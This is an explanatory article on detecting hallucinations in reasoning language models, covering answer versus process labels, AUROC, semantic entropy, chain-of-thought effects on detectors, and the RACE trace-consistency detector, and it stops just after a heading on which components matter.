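# Detecting hallucinations from reasoning traces: scoring how an answer is reached

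## Reasoning traces, final answers and two kinds of error

Language models sometimes present false or unsupported statements as true, which researchers call hallucination. A hallucination detector is a program that gives each output a risk score, so that a person or another program can check or withhold the riskiest ones. Early detectors had little to work on besides the answer. Many current models write out their working before they answer, and this text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, is often much longer than the answer. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected one group of hallucinated answers that averaged about 210 tokens (words or parts of words), while the traces before them averaged about 1,400.

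A detector can now score both a model's answer and how the model reached it. It is harder to establish whether detectors that use the trace actually do this. The trace usually contains the final answer, and its length tends to vary with the difficulty of the question. A detector can perform well by using either of these, without judging any of the reasoning steps.

### From question to trace to answer

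A language model generates text one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, so the model can use intermediate results it has already written down. In 2022 researchers began to exploit this with chain-of-thought prompting. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common forms. In the first, the prompt contains a few solved examples that show the working: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, the cans hold 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then follows the same pattern on a new question. The second form uses no examples and just adds the line "Let's think step by step".

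Wang and colleagues write a model's output as *T, A = M(x, C)*, where the model *M* takes a prompt *x* and a context *C* and returns a reasoning trace *T* and an answer *A*. An answer-only detector scores *A*, or the agreement among several sampled answers. A trace-aware detector also uses *T*.

Large reasoning models write a long trace without any such prompting. The best-known early ones are OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Wang and colleagues see no obvious difference in structure between most of these models and earlier chat models. The models differ in their training, usually reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs and adjusts the model to produce more like them.

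### The answer label and the process label

To test a detector, researchers need to know which outputs were bad, and an output can have an error in its reasoning, its final answer or both. Suppose a model is asked what twelve pens cost at £2 for three, with a quarter off. Twelve pens are four lots of three, so they cost £8 before the discount and £6 after it. Suppose also that the model produces four traces, which all reach £8 correctly and then continue as follows.

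| Trace | Steps after £8 | Announced answer | Answer label | Process label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a quarter of 8 is 2; 8 − 2 = 6 | £6 | right | valid |
| B | a quarter of 8 is 3; 8 − 3 = 6 | £6 | right | flawed |
| C | a quarter of 8 is 3; 8 − 3 = 5 | £5 | wrong | flawed |
| D | a quarter of 8 is 2; 8 − 2 = 6 | £8 | wrong | valid |

The answer label records whether the final answer is right, and the process label records whether the steps are valid. Trace B contains two errors that cancel out. Trace C contains only one error, since 8 − 3 is 5, but its final answer is wrong. In trace D, the reasoning body (the trace without the lines that announce the final answer) is sound, and the model makes an error only when it states its result. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, lists this failure as a "think–answer mismatch". The process label in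 the table covers only the reasoning body. If the announcement counted as a step, D would be marked as flawed too.

In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the same wrong answer can come from different failures, which need different repairs. Trace C needs a corrected step, while for trace D it is enough to compare the answer with the working above it.

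Almost all studies of hallucination detection score their detectors against the answer label. This label is easy to produce because a program can compare the final answer with a reference answer. A process label requires a person or another model to go through the trace step by step. Even checking separate factual claims is slow. For *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of difficult factual questions, two postgraduates took about ten hours to check some 120 claims from ten model responses against the academic literature.

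### Why training leaves the steps unchecked

Developers simplify the training of reasoning models in the same way. They can reward each step of a trace, which requires a second model to judge the steps, or give one reward for the whole output. Since DeepSeek-R1, the most common method has been what Wang and colleagues call a verifiable reward, in which a simple fixed function, rather than a judging model, checks the outcome and usually returns a yes or a no. For a mathematics question, this amounts to training on the answer label. Traces A and B would earn the same reward, and C and D would earn nothing, even though the working in D contains no errors.

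Rewarding only the final answer probably encourages sound reasoning to some extent, because sound steps reach the right answer more reliably than errors that cancel out. But *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) suggests that this pressure can be weak. The paper follows one family of chemistry models, Chem-R, through successive stages of training and measures the share of claims in the traces that are fabricated. The share was 34.7% in the original general-purpose model and 22.1% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer left it at 22.6%. It fell to 4.3% only when the reward also depended on whether the claims in the trace were grounded. Task performance had already levelled off by then, while many claims in the traces were still fabricated, and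 the answer labels would not have revealed this. These results come from one model family in one science, so the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere.

### AUROC, the usual measure

Most results in this field are reported as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong case as riskier than a random right one. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers the risk scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers the scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The 0.9 is above all three right answers' scores, and the 0.4 is above 0.1 and 0.3 but below 0.6. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1.

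Some papers write AUC instead of AUROC, or give it as a percentage. For example, Lu and colleagues report that several existing detection methods stayed below 55% on long traces, meaning an AUROC under 0.55, which is barely better than chance. AUROC measures only ranking, so a detector with a high score may still need a carefully chosen threshold before anyone can use it to block answers.

In the pens example, a detector that judges every step correctly would do no better than chance when its AUROC is measured against the answer label. It would give B and C a risk of 1 and A and D a risk of 0, but the wrong answers are C and D. Across the four pairs of one wrong and one right answer, it would rank C above A correctly, tie C with B and D with A, and incorrectly rank D below B. With half a point for each tie, that makes two points out of four, an AUROC of 0.5. A detector that checked only whether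 the answer was £6 would score 1 without reading the reasoning.

The four traces are an extreme case, because the two labels differ for half of them. In a test set with mostly traces like A and C, a detector that judges steps well would also do well on the answer label. But so would the detector that uses only the price, and AUROC would not distinguish the two.

### Who can see the trace

The information a detector can use depends on its operator's access to the model. A black-box detector uses only text. A white-box detector also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens, or the model's internal states, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. White-box methods generally require the operator to run the model, which is possible with open models, whose makers publish the weights. Black-box methods that read the trace still need access to it,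 which the makers of several leading models do not provide.

According to OpenAI's developer documentation, which recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, the programming interface does not expose raw reasoning tokens. Developers get no reasoning text unless they request a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. For Claude Fable 5.2, the thinking field is empty by default, and developers who request its contents receive a summary written by a different model. Several Claude models may also refuse requests to include their internal reasoning in the ordinary answer. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers Gemini 4 Argon, describes a default of final output alone, with summaries on request and an encrypted record of the model's reasoning state. SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* describes readable summaries for Grok 4.7, with the reasoning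 itself available only in encrypted form.

Two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, instead return the model's reasoning in a separate field. Moonshot AI's *use thinking models* documents this field for Kimi K3.1 Pro, where it comes before the answer, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents the same kind of field for the DeepSeek V4 models.

OpenAI withheld raw reasoning traces from the launch of o1. The developer Simon Willison objected at the time in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. One of the company's reasons was competitive advantage, which Willison took to mean keeping rivals from training their own models on the traces. Anthropic later stopped returning full traces in its newer models. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary.

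A summary is a poor substitute for the full trace when detecting hallucinations. Yu and colleagues grant that it can help in checking an answer, but it cannot establish what happened in the steps it leaves out. A summary of trace B might read "works out the discount, subtracts it from £8 and gets £6", which omits both errors. Outsiders who use GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 are therefore limited to detectors that work on answers or summaries, while the companies themselves can use any detector. This is also why most experiments on trace-aware detection use open models, which are smaller and weaker than the leading closed ones. Even a complete trace is text that the model generated, and it may not show what led the model to its answer.

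### How often reasoning models hallucinate

Early evidence suggested that models that work through a question before answering hallucinate more than ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues, whose survey covers papers up to June 2025, cite several studies that found this both on factual questions and on questions without an answer, which reasoning models were worse at declining. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) suggests in its overview of earlier work that this may happen because a long trace gives a model more room to introduce unsupported claims, and because an early mistake can grow as later steps build on it.

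Two benchmarks give mixed results on whether reasoning increases hallucination. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which consists of questions about terms and entities that do not exist, reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning models overall, though they did better when asked only whether the thing existed. However, more reasoning did not increase hallucination, and the open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models against a known reference world, the amount of reasoning hardly affected GPT-5.5, whose hallucination rate was 4.8% with reasoning off and between 4.8% and 5.0% with it on. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to between 7.7% and 8.1% with it, mostly because of questions about causes, where its rate rose from 19.7% to as much as 27.1%.

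The rates are far higher on harder material. Fan and colleagues held multi-turn conversations with models on law, medicine, research and programming, starting from 950 questions, and looked up the sources that the models cited. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. Turning on reasoning lowered the rates, but more reasoning effort did not reliably lower them further. All of these models are at least a generation behind those now on sale.

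The figures also do not all measure the same thing. Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination when it lacks support, and they explicitly exclude reasoning errors such as 1 + 1 = 3. Their definition would exclude the slips in traces B and C, whereas a detection study that scores against the answer label would count C and D as hallucinations.

Training a model to reason may make it less truthful. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes the evidence for this as growing but disputed in fully trained models. Using a stricter standard, Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources for a study in which one specified change improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability while everything else stayed the same, and found none. Most comparisons are between two finished models, which differ in their data and rewards as well as in how much they reason. The trade-off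 is therefore unproven, though it may still exist.

There is better evidence that hallucinated and correct answers have different traces. Lu and colleagues built their questions from the technical documents that define internet protocols, so that they could check every claim. When the answer was correct, 0.7% of the claims in the trace were false. When the model hallucinated, the share was 12.8% for questions with sound premises and 18.1% for questions in which the researchers had planted errors. In hallucinated cases with sound premises, the model also went back over its earlier claims about twice as often as in correct cases, and used about twice as many words like "perhaps" and "maybe". Lu and colleagues kept only questions on which repeated attempts agreed closely, so the differences are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use. A detector could look for false claims or for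 hesitant wording, but a detector that responds to hesitant wording has not checked whether any of the claims are true.

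## Detectors that look only at the answer

A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a different output each time. A model that has learned the answer will usually repeat it, perhaps in other words, while a model that is guessing tends to vary its answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for the target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes names the right protein variant (KRAS G12C), sometimes a wrong one (KRAS G12D). They call answers that are both wrong and arbitrary confabulations. Most answer-only detectors turn this variation into a risk score.

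### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, the best-known of these scores, is computed in three steps. First, the detector samples several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten. They also generated one more answer with little randomness and marked it right or wrong.

Next, the detector groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong in the same group. A second language model, here GPT-3.5, judges entailment. The detector compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group, and an answer that matches none of them starts a new group.

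The last step computes the entropy of the groups, *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the probability of group *k*. The standard version calculates *p*ₖ from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of sampled answers in each group, so it also works on black-box models. Farquhar and colleagues found that it did about as well.

Suppose a model answers the pens question ten times, and says £6 six times, £5 three times and £8 once. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, divides by this maximum, which turns 0.90 into 0.39. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, even if all ten are £5, which is wrong. The score applies to the question as a whole, so £6 and £5 both get 0.90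 in the first case.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions, using six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, and none of the three methods they compared it with reached 0.70. The models answered in a single sentence, without reasoning first. Some of the errors came from the grouping step. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the detector counted these as two meanings and raised a false alarm.

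### Other answer-only measures

Grouping by meaning is unnecessary when answers are short and have a standard form. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) mostly just extracted the final answer from each output to a mathematics question and counted exact matches. The model's confidence is then the share of outputs that give the most common answer, which is 60% in the pens example. This measure ignores how the other answers are split, so a split of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 also gives 60%, although its entropy is higher, at 1.23.

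Nakkiran and colleagues also propose why how often a model repeats an answer should track its accuracy. A base model has only had the initial training, in which it learns to predict text. Suppose it puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each of a set of questions, but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability a little would improve its predictions, and training tends to find improvements that are easy to learn. This one is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers are likely to be distributed. In the experiments, almost all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, meaning that answers with 70% agreement were right about 70% of the time. Models trained further to follow instructions were often overconfident.

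*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applies the same idea to longer texts. It samples more responses to the same prompt and checks whether they support the statements in the original. Its five versions differ in how they compare the texts. One counts shared word sequences, another uses a model trained to spot contradictions, and a third asks a language model whether the samples support a sentence.

Other measures compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.75, then computes semantic entropy as usual. *SINdex* (2025) also multiplies each group's share by the average similarity of the answers in it. If the six £6 answers had an average similarity of 0.9, their share would fall from 0.60 to 0.54, and the index would rise slightly.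 RACE, a trace-aware detector from *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025), uses SINdex for the answer part of its score.

Length-normalised token entropy does not group answers by meaning. It averages each sampled answer's log-probability over its tokens, so that long answers do not score as more uncertain just for being long, and computes the entropy from those averages. The score is still high when the sampled answers state the same fact in many different ways, which is probably why this measure reached only 0.691 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues.

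Another approach is to ask the model whether it is right. P(True) shows the model several of its own sampled answers, then the answer in question, and asks whether that answer is true or false. The confidence score is the probability the model assigns to "true". This method had an AUROC of 0.698 in the same tests, though it seemed to improve with model size. A cruder method asks the model to state its confidence as a number. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral strongly tended to overstate their confidence.

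### Two blind spots

A detector that looks only at answers cannot distinguish a model that makes the same mistake every time from one that knows the answer. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover such errors, which can arise when the training data contain a common misconception. Such errors are not rare. *HACK* (2025) found that, when models hallucinated despite having the relevant knowledge, between 9% and 43% of the hallucinations came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

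Rewording the question may expose some of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates questions that a model gets wrong in every wording from those that it gets right in at least one other wording. Repeating the original prompt could miss an error of the second type, while a reworded prompt might reveal it. (Confusingly, the paper uses "confabulation" for answers that are wrong in every wording, which is nearly the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by it.)

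Answer-only methods also miss errors in the reasoning when a model's samples agree on an answer. If ten traces for the pens question all end in £6, the entropy is 0, even if some contain the two cancelling errors of trace B and others invent a different discount. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. A model was asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its reasoning listed all four as symptoms, including bradycardia (a slow heartbeat). It then chose bradycardia, the correct answer, and its confidence was about ten percentage points higher than when it answered directly.

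This second weakness does not show up in most tests, because the answer label counts such cases as right. Fixing the first weakness takes some evidence besides agreement. The second also calls for process labels, because without them nobody can tell whether a detector has fixed it.

### When the model reasons first

The early tests mostly used direct answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) examined how the detectors are affected when the model reasons before it answers. They compared direct answers with answers from three prompting methods: plain chain-of-thought, least-to-most prompting (which has the model split the question into subproblems) and minimum reasoning path prompting (which asks for several basic operations in each step).

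The researchers began with multiple-choice questions and computed the risk score from the probabilities of the answer options. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct and the two models in the table, which shows results for direct answers and then for plain chain-of-thought. The second model in the table is a small one that learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. To get direct answers from it, they switched off its reasoning by inserting an empty thinking block.

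| Model | Questions | Accuracy (%) | Entropy (paper's scale) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge (science) | 90.5 → 97.7 | 24.0 → 6.6 | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 90.2 → 95.0 | 26.3 → 13.5 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| | MMLU (57 subjects) | 80.8 → 91.6 | 46.9 → 21.4 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | ARC-Challenge | 67.4 → 87.9 | 67.7 → 4.9 | 0.78 → 0.70 |
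| | CommonsenseQA | 59.3 → 72.4 | 82.6 → 5.5 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| | MMLU | 54.6 → 77.4 | 80.7 → 10.6 | 0.72 → 0.64 |

Reasoning made both models more accurate and much more confident, but it made their confidence less useful for identifying wrong answers. After reasoning on ARC-Challenge, the DeepSeek model assigned about as high a probability to its wrong answers as to its answers overall.

For the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues kept these three models and added Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They used three sets of factual questions (HaluEval, PopQA and TriviaQA) and one of news articles to summarise (CNN/Daily Mail). They labelled each output in two ways, by matching its text to a reference and by comparing meanings, and ran eight detectors, some of which also use the model's internal states. Across three prompts, four models, four datasets, two labelling methods and eight detectors, the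 AUROC was lower than with direct answering in 440 of 768 comparisons (57%).

| Detector | What it scores | AUROC fell in |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised certainty | the model's stated confidence | 42 of 54 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | whether a language model finds support in the samples | 68 of 96 |
| In-Context Sharpness | how concentrated the internal activity is on parts of the context | 68 of 96 |
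| Perplexity | the average probability of the tokens | 64 of 96 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | contradictions between the output and the samples | 56 of 96 |
| Hidden Score | the spread of internal states within one output | 53 of 96 |
| EigenScore | the spread of the samples' embeddings | 48 of 96 |
| Attention Score | how the model distributes its attention over the text | 41 of 96 |

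Verbalised certainty has a smaller total because its published results leave out the DeepSeek model and the summaries. The overall share is 61% without the missing comparisons.

The overall tendency for AUROC to fall is moderate, since it would fall in about half of the comparisons by chance even if reasoning had no effect. Individual changes are often large, though, and go in both directions. On TriviaQA with labels based on text matching, plain chain-of-thought lowered the AUROC of the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT from 0.82 to 0.78 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.71 to 0.54 for the DeepSeek model. On HaluEval with labels based on meaning, the AUROC of perplexity rose from 0.63 to 0.76 for Mistral.

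Cheng and colleagues conclude that detectors based on agreement among samples hold up best, and that those based on internal states or the model's own judgement hold up less well. Their counts support this for the model's own judgement, but less clearly for internal states, because the performance of the Attention Score, which uses internal states, fell least often of all. Perplexity, normally a weak baseline, did as well as many more elaborate detectors once the models reasoned first.

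The correctness labels also depend on how answers are graded. On HaluEval, plain chain-of-thought raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 40% to 77% when answers were graded by meaning, but only from 30% to 37% when they were graded by text matching. The prompt may have changed how the model worded its answers as well as how often it was right. Reasoning also changes which questions the model gets wrong. If it corrects the easy mistakes, only the harder ones are left to detect, and the detector's AUROC could fall even if the signals for each question stayed the same. The study included no closed models and no model larger than 70 billion parameters.

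### Why a wrong answer can look more certain

Once a model has written a trace, its answer depends on the trace as well as the question. If the trace ends with "8 − 3 = 5", the model will almost certainly answer £5. The probability of that token then mostly measures whether the answer follows from the trace, and is only weak evidence of whether the trace is right.

An identity expresses this effect for a question *x*, a trace *T* and an answer *A*: *H(A | x) = I(A; T | x) + H(A | x, T)*. The left side is the model's total uncertainty about the answer it will reach. The first term on the right is the part the trace removes, and the second is the uncertainty that remains given the trace. Suppose again that a model reaches £6, £5 and £8 in 60%, 30% and 10% of its attempts, and that every trace fixes its answer. The total is still 0.90 nats, but the remaining uncertainty is 0. A detector that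 generates ten new traces and compares their answers can still measure the total. A detector that reads the answer's token probabilities after a single trace gets a value near 0, whichever answer the trace led to.

A trace can similarly mislead a model that rates its own answer. Cheng and colleagues asked a model for Walter Matthau's first film. With least-to-most prompting, it gave a wrong answer that included the phrase "Based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still showed some disagreement, with 3 of 15 samples in one test and 1 of 20 in another naming the correct film, *The Kentuckian*.

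Fu and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to seven models, including GPT-4o, and found that reasoning raised the models' confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones. As a control, they then kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. The model's accuracy on these questions is the same in both conditions, so any change in calibration must come from its confidence. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B but only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

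Reasoning makes some measures of confidence worse, but it can improve the confidence a model states. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets, and found that the reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 cases. They credit behaviours such as backtracking and trying other approaches, which let a model revise its confidence as it goes. This does not contradict the results for verbalised certainty above, which come only from models without reasoning training.

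Agreement among samples can understate a model's reliability. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often appeared only slightly more often than the others. Such a model is underconfident, but its AUROC may still be good if its samples agree even less on the few questions it gets wrong.

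### The case for answer-only methods

Methods that compare sampled answers need only the text of those answers, so they work even on models whose makers hide the reasoning trace. They also need no labelled examples, so they do not depend on new questions resembling the labelled ones. Farquhar and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one set of questions performed worse on another.

They also take little compute for short, direct answers, but more for reasoning models. In the hallucinated cases Lu and colleagues collected, a trace and its answer came to about 1,600 tokens, so ten samples would take about 16,000. Semantic entropy also needs a second model to compare the meanings. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation with a Bayesian estimate of the entropy. Perplexity needs only one output, but requires token probabilities and is one of the measures a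 trace can distort.

Researchers still build on these methods. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), for example, uses semantic entropy with much the same grouping procedure as Farquhar and colleagues. These methods are also a strong baseline for trace-aware detectors, because agreement among answers is direct evidence about the answer label. A trace-aware detector must beat a count of matching answers to justify the extra work of reading the trace.

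## Comparing several lines of reasoning for the same question

Sampled answers can agree even when their reasoning traces differ. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* gives an example from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. The question was "Robert Smith founded the multinational company headquartered in what city?" Three of four outputs from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave the same wrong answer, New York City. One trace reached it through Smith Barney, another through a company identified as "Smith & Nance" and a third through the advertising firm Ogilvy. The fourth trace contained the guess "Smithson's Insurance" and ended with the answer Washington, D.C.

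An answer-only detector would find that three of the four answers match, which looks fairly safe, but comparing the traces would show a different company in each. RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation), the detector introduced in the paper, makes both comparisons and adds the results.

Earlier work also compared explanations. *Cycles of Thought* (2024) measured a model's confidence by how stable its explanations were, and *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (2025) turned explanations into graphs and counted the edits needed to turn one graph into another. RACE is designed for the much longer traces of reasoning models.

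### The uncertainty that RACE tries to measure

RACE starts from an identity for the joint entropy of a trace *R* and an answer *A*, given a question *Q*:

*H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R; A | Q)*

The first term on the right is how much the traces vary between attempts, and the second is how much the answers vary. The third, the mutual information, is how much the trace reveals about the answer. Subtracting it avoids counting the same variation twice.

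If every trace fixes its answer, as in the earlier pens example, the last two terms are equal and cancel, so only the variation in the traces remains. In practice, five or ten samples are far too few to estimate the entropy of texts hundreds of tokens long. RACE's score is therefore motivated by the identity but not derived from it. The score uses a rough substitute for each term, and these substitutes do not cancel.

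Joint entropy can also be high when the answer is correct. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) points out that one question can have several plausible traces that lead to the same answer. For example, a model could take a quarter off the £8 total for the pens, or reduce the price of three pens to £1.50 and then multiply by four. RACE partly allows for this by looking for contradictions between traces, since two different methods need not contradict each other.

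### Shortening the traces

RACE scores one main output, which the model generates by always choosing the most probable token. It compares this output with five others sampled at random.

Long traces contain false starts and repetition, so two sound traces might seem to conflict only because one includes an abandoned idea. RACE first passes every trace through an extractor, a small language model that keeps the steps leading to the answer. The extractor takes the question, the answer and the trace as input: *C = f(Q, A, R)*.

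To train it, the researchers collected traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and had a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, write six summaries of each. The prompt asked for summaries that left out exploration and backtracking but stayed faithful to the trace, including its errors. They kept only summaries from which the larger model could reach the original answer, then picked a short one. They also required every step to follow from the original trace according to a language-inference model, a classifier that estimates whether one text entails or contradicts another. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,000 of these examples.

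Training mainly shortened the extractor's output. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, the trained extractor wrote about 85 to 100 tokens per trace, while the untrained model wrote 330 to 420 with the same prompt. Using the untrained model instead lowered RACE's AUROC by only 0.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but by 5.7 points for QwQ-32B.

### The four components

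**Reasoning consistency** looks for contradictions between the main trace and the others, after shortening:

*S_CC = Σⱼ wⱼ × (1/N) Σᵢ δ(cⱼ, Cᵢ)*

Here *cⱼ* is step *j* of the main trace, *Cᵢ* is one of the *N* sampled traces, and δ is the probability that the two contradict each other, as estimated by a language-inference model. The weight *wⱼ* depends on attention, a measure of how much a language model draws on each earlier token as it processes a later one. RACE averages the attention from the answer's tokens to the tokens of each step, then scales the results so that the weights add to 1. The attention values come from the extractor, so RACE does not need the internal states of the model it is checking.

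Suppose the main trace for the pens has three steps: the pens cost £8, a quarter of 8 is 3, and the price is £5. If the steps have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and average contradiction probabilities of 0, 0.8 and 0.6, the score is (0.2 × 0) + (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.58.

**Answer uncertainty**, *S_AA*, is the SINdex score of the sampled answers, which is close to their semantic entropy.

**Reasoning–answer alignment** measures how well the main trace predicts the sampled answers:

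*S_CA = (1/N) Σᵢ H̄(Aᵢ | Q, C_main)*

The extractor reads the question, the shortened main trace, and then a sampled answer *Aᵢ*. *H̄* is the extractor's average uncertainty over the tokens of that answer, and it should be higher if the answer does not fit the trace.

**Internal coherence** compares the named entities, such as people and companies, in the main trace before and after shortening:

*S_Coh = |E_R \ E_C| / |E_R|*

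The score is the share of entities in the original trace that the extractor dropped. If a trace names five companies and the extractor keeps two, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. The researchers treat a high score as a sign of speculation.

RACE adds the four components without weighting them: *S_RACE = S_AA + S_CA + S_CC + S_Coh*. *S_CC* and *S_Coh* cannot exceed 1, but *S_AA* reaches about 1.6 when all five answers differ, so the components do not influence the total equally.

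### How well RACE works

The tests of RACE used four question-answering datasets with between 1,800 and 7,993 questions each. The models answered HotpotQA, TriviaQA and NQ-Open questions from memory and SQuAD questions from a supplied passage. The tests covered seven reasoning models, most with 7 to 32 billion parameters, plus the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage. "Contradictions, full traces" is a simplified version of *S_CC* that uses the original traces, and "RACE, full traces" is the whole method without shortening the traces.

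| Questions | Model | Semantic entropy | SINdex | Contradictions, full traces | RACE, full traces | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.98 | 74.50 | 61.22 | 75.48 | 77.62 |
| | QwQ-32B | 55.31 | 78.19 | 66.32 | 79.09 | 81.01 |
| TriviaQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.33 | 77.22 | 60.42 | 77.36 | 80.60 |
| | QwQ-32B | 65.23 | 88.75 | 70.44 | 89.01 | 90.96 |
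| NQ-Open | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.95 | 72.24 | 65.98 | 75.80 | 78.61 |
| | QwQ-32B | 50.95 | 72.45 | 62.82 | 74.08 | 76.30 |
| SQuAD | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.41 | 71.20 | 55.31 | 70.81 | 78.27 |
| | QwQ-32B | 80.33 | 79.16 | 54.07 | 74.70 | 77.40 |

RACE had the highest AUROC in 27 of the 28 combinations of reasoning model and dataset. The exception was SQuAD with QwQ-32B, where semantic entropy and SINdex both did better. SINdex is the most useful comparison because it is one of RACE's four components, so any difference between the two comes from the other three. Averaged over all 28 combinations, RACE scored about 3.6 points higher than SINdex.

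Some of this gain may not come from reasoning traces. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, with and without a prompt to think step by step. Without the prompt there was no separate trace, so RACE used the whole output as both trace and answer. Its average lead over SINdex was 2.7 points with step-by-step reasoning and 2.3 points without it. This is only one model, and direct answers can include some explanation, but the trace seems to have added little to RACE's advantage for this model.

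The tests also left out the longest traces, because the researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens and discarded any main output that had not finished reasoning by then. Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues later ran RACE on longer traces in *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026). Qwen3-8B's average trace length ranged from 2,294 tokens on factual questions to 7,808 on programming problems. RACE's AUROC was between 70.55 and 80.82 for that model, but only between 59.02 and 64.62 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For the second model, semantic entropy did much better than RACE on programming problems, with an AUROC of 72.52 against 59.02.

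On questions that combine several facts, Fang and colleagues measured a score of 64.62 for RACE with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while RACE's developers had reported 78.56 for the same model on HotpotQA. Fang and colleagues used a different mix of questions and a different judge, and some of their test sets were small. The programming set, for example, had only about 100 problems. They were also presenting a competing detector. Their results are therefore not a direct replication, but they suggest that RACE's performance depends heavily on the model and the task.

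### Which components matter

The researchers also tested each component separately on HotpotQA.

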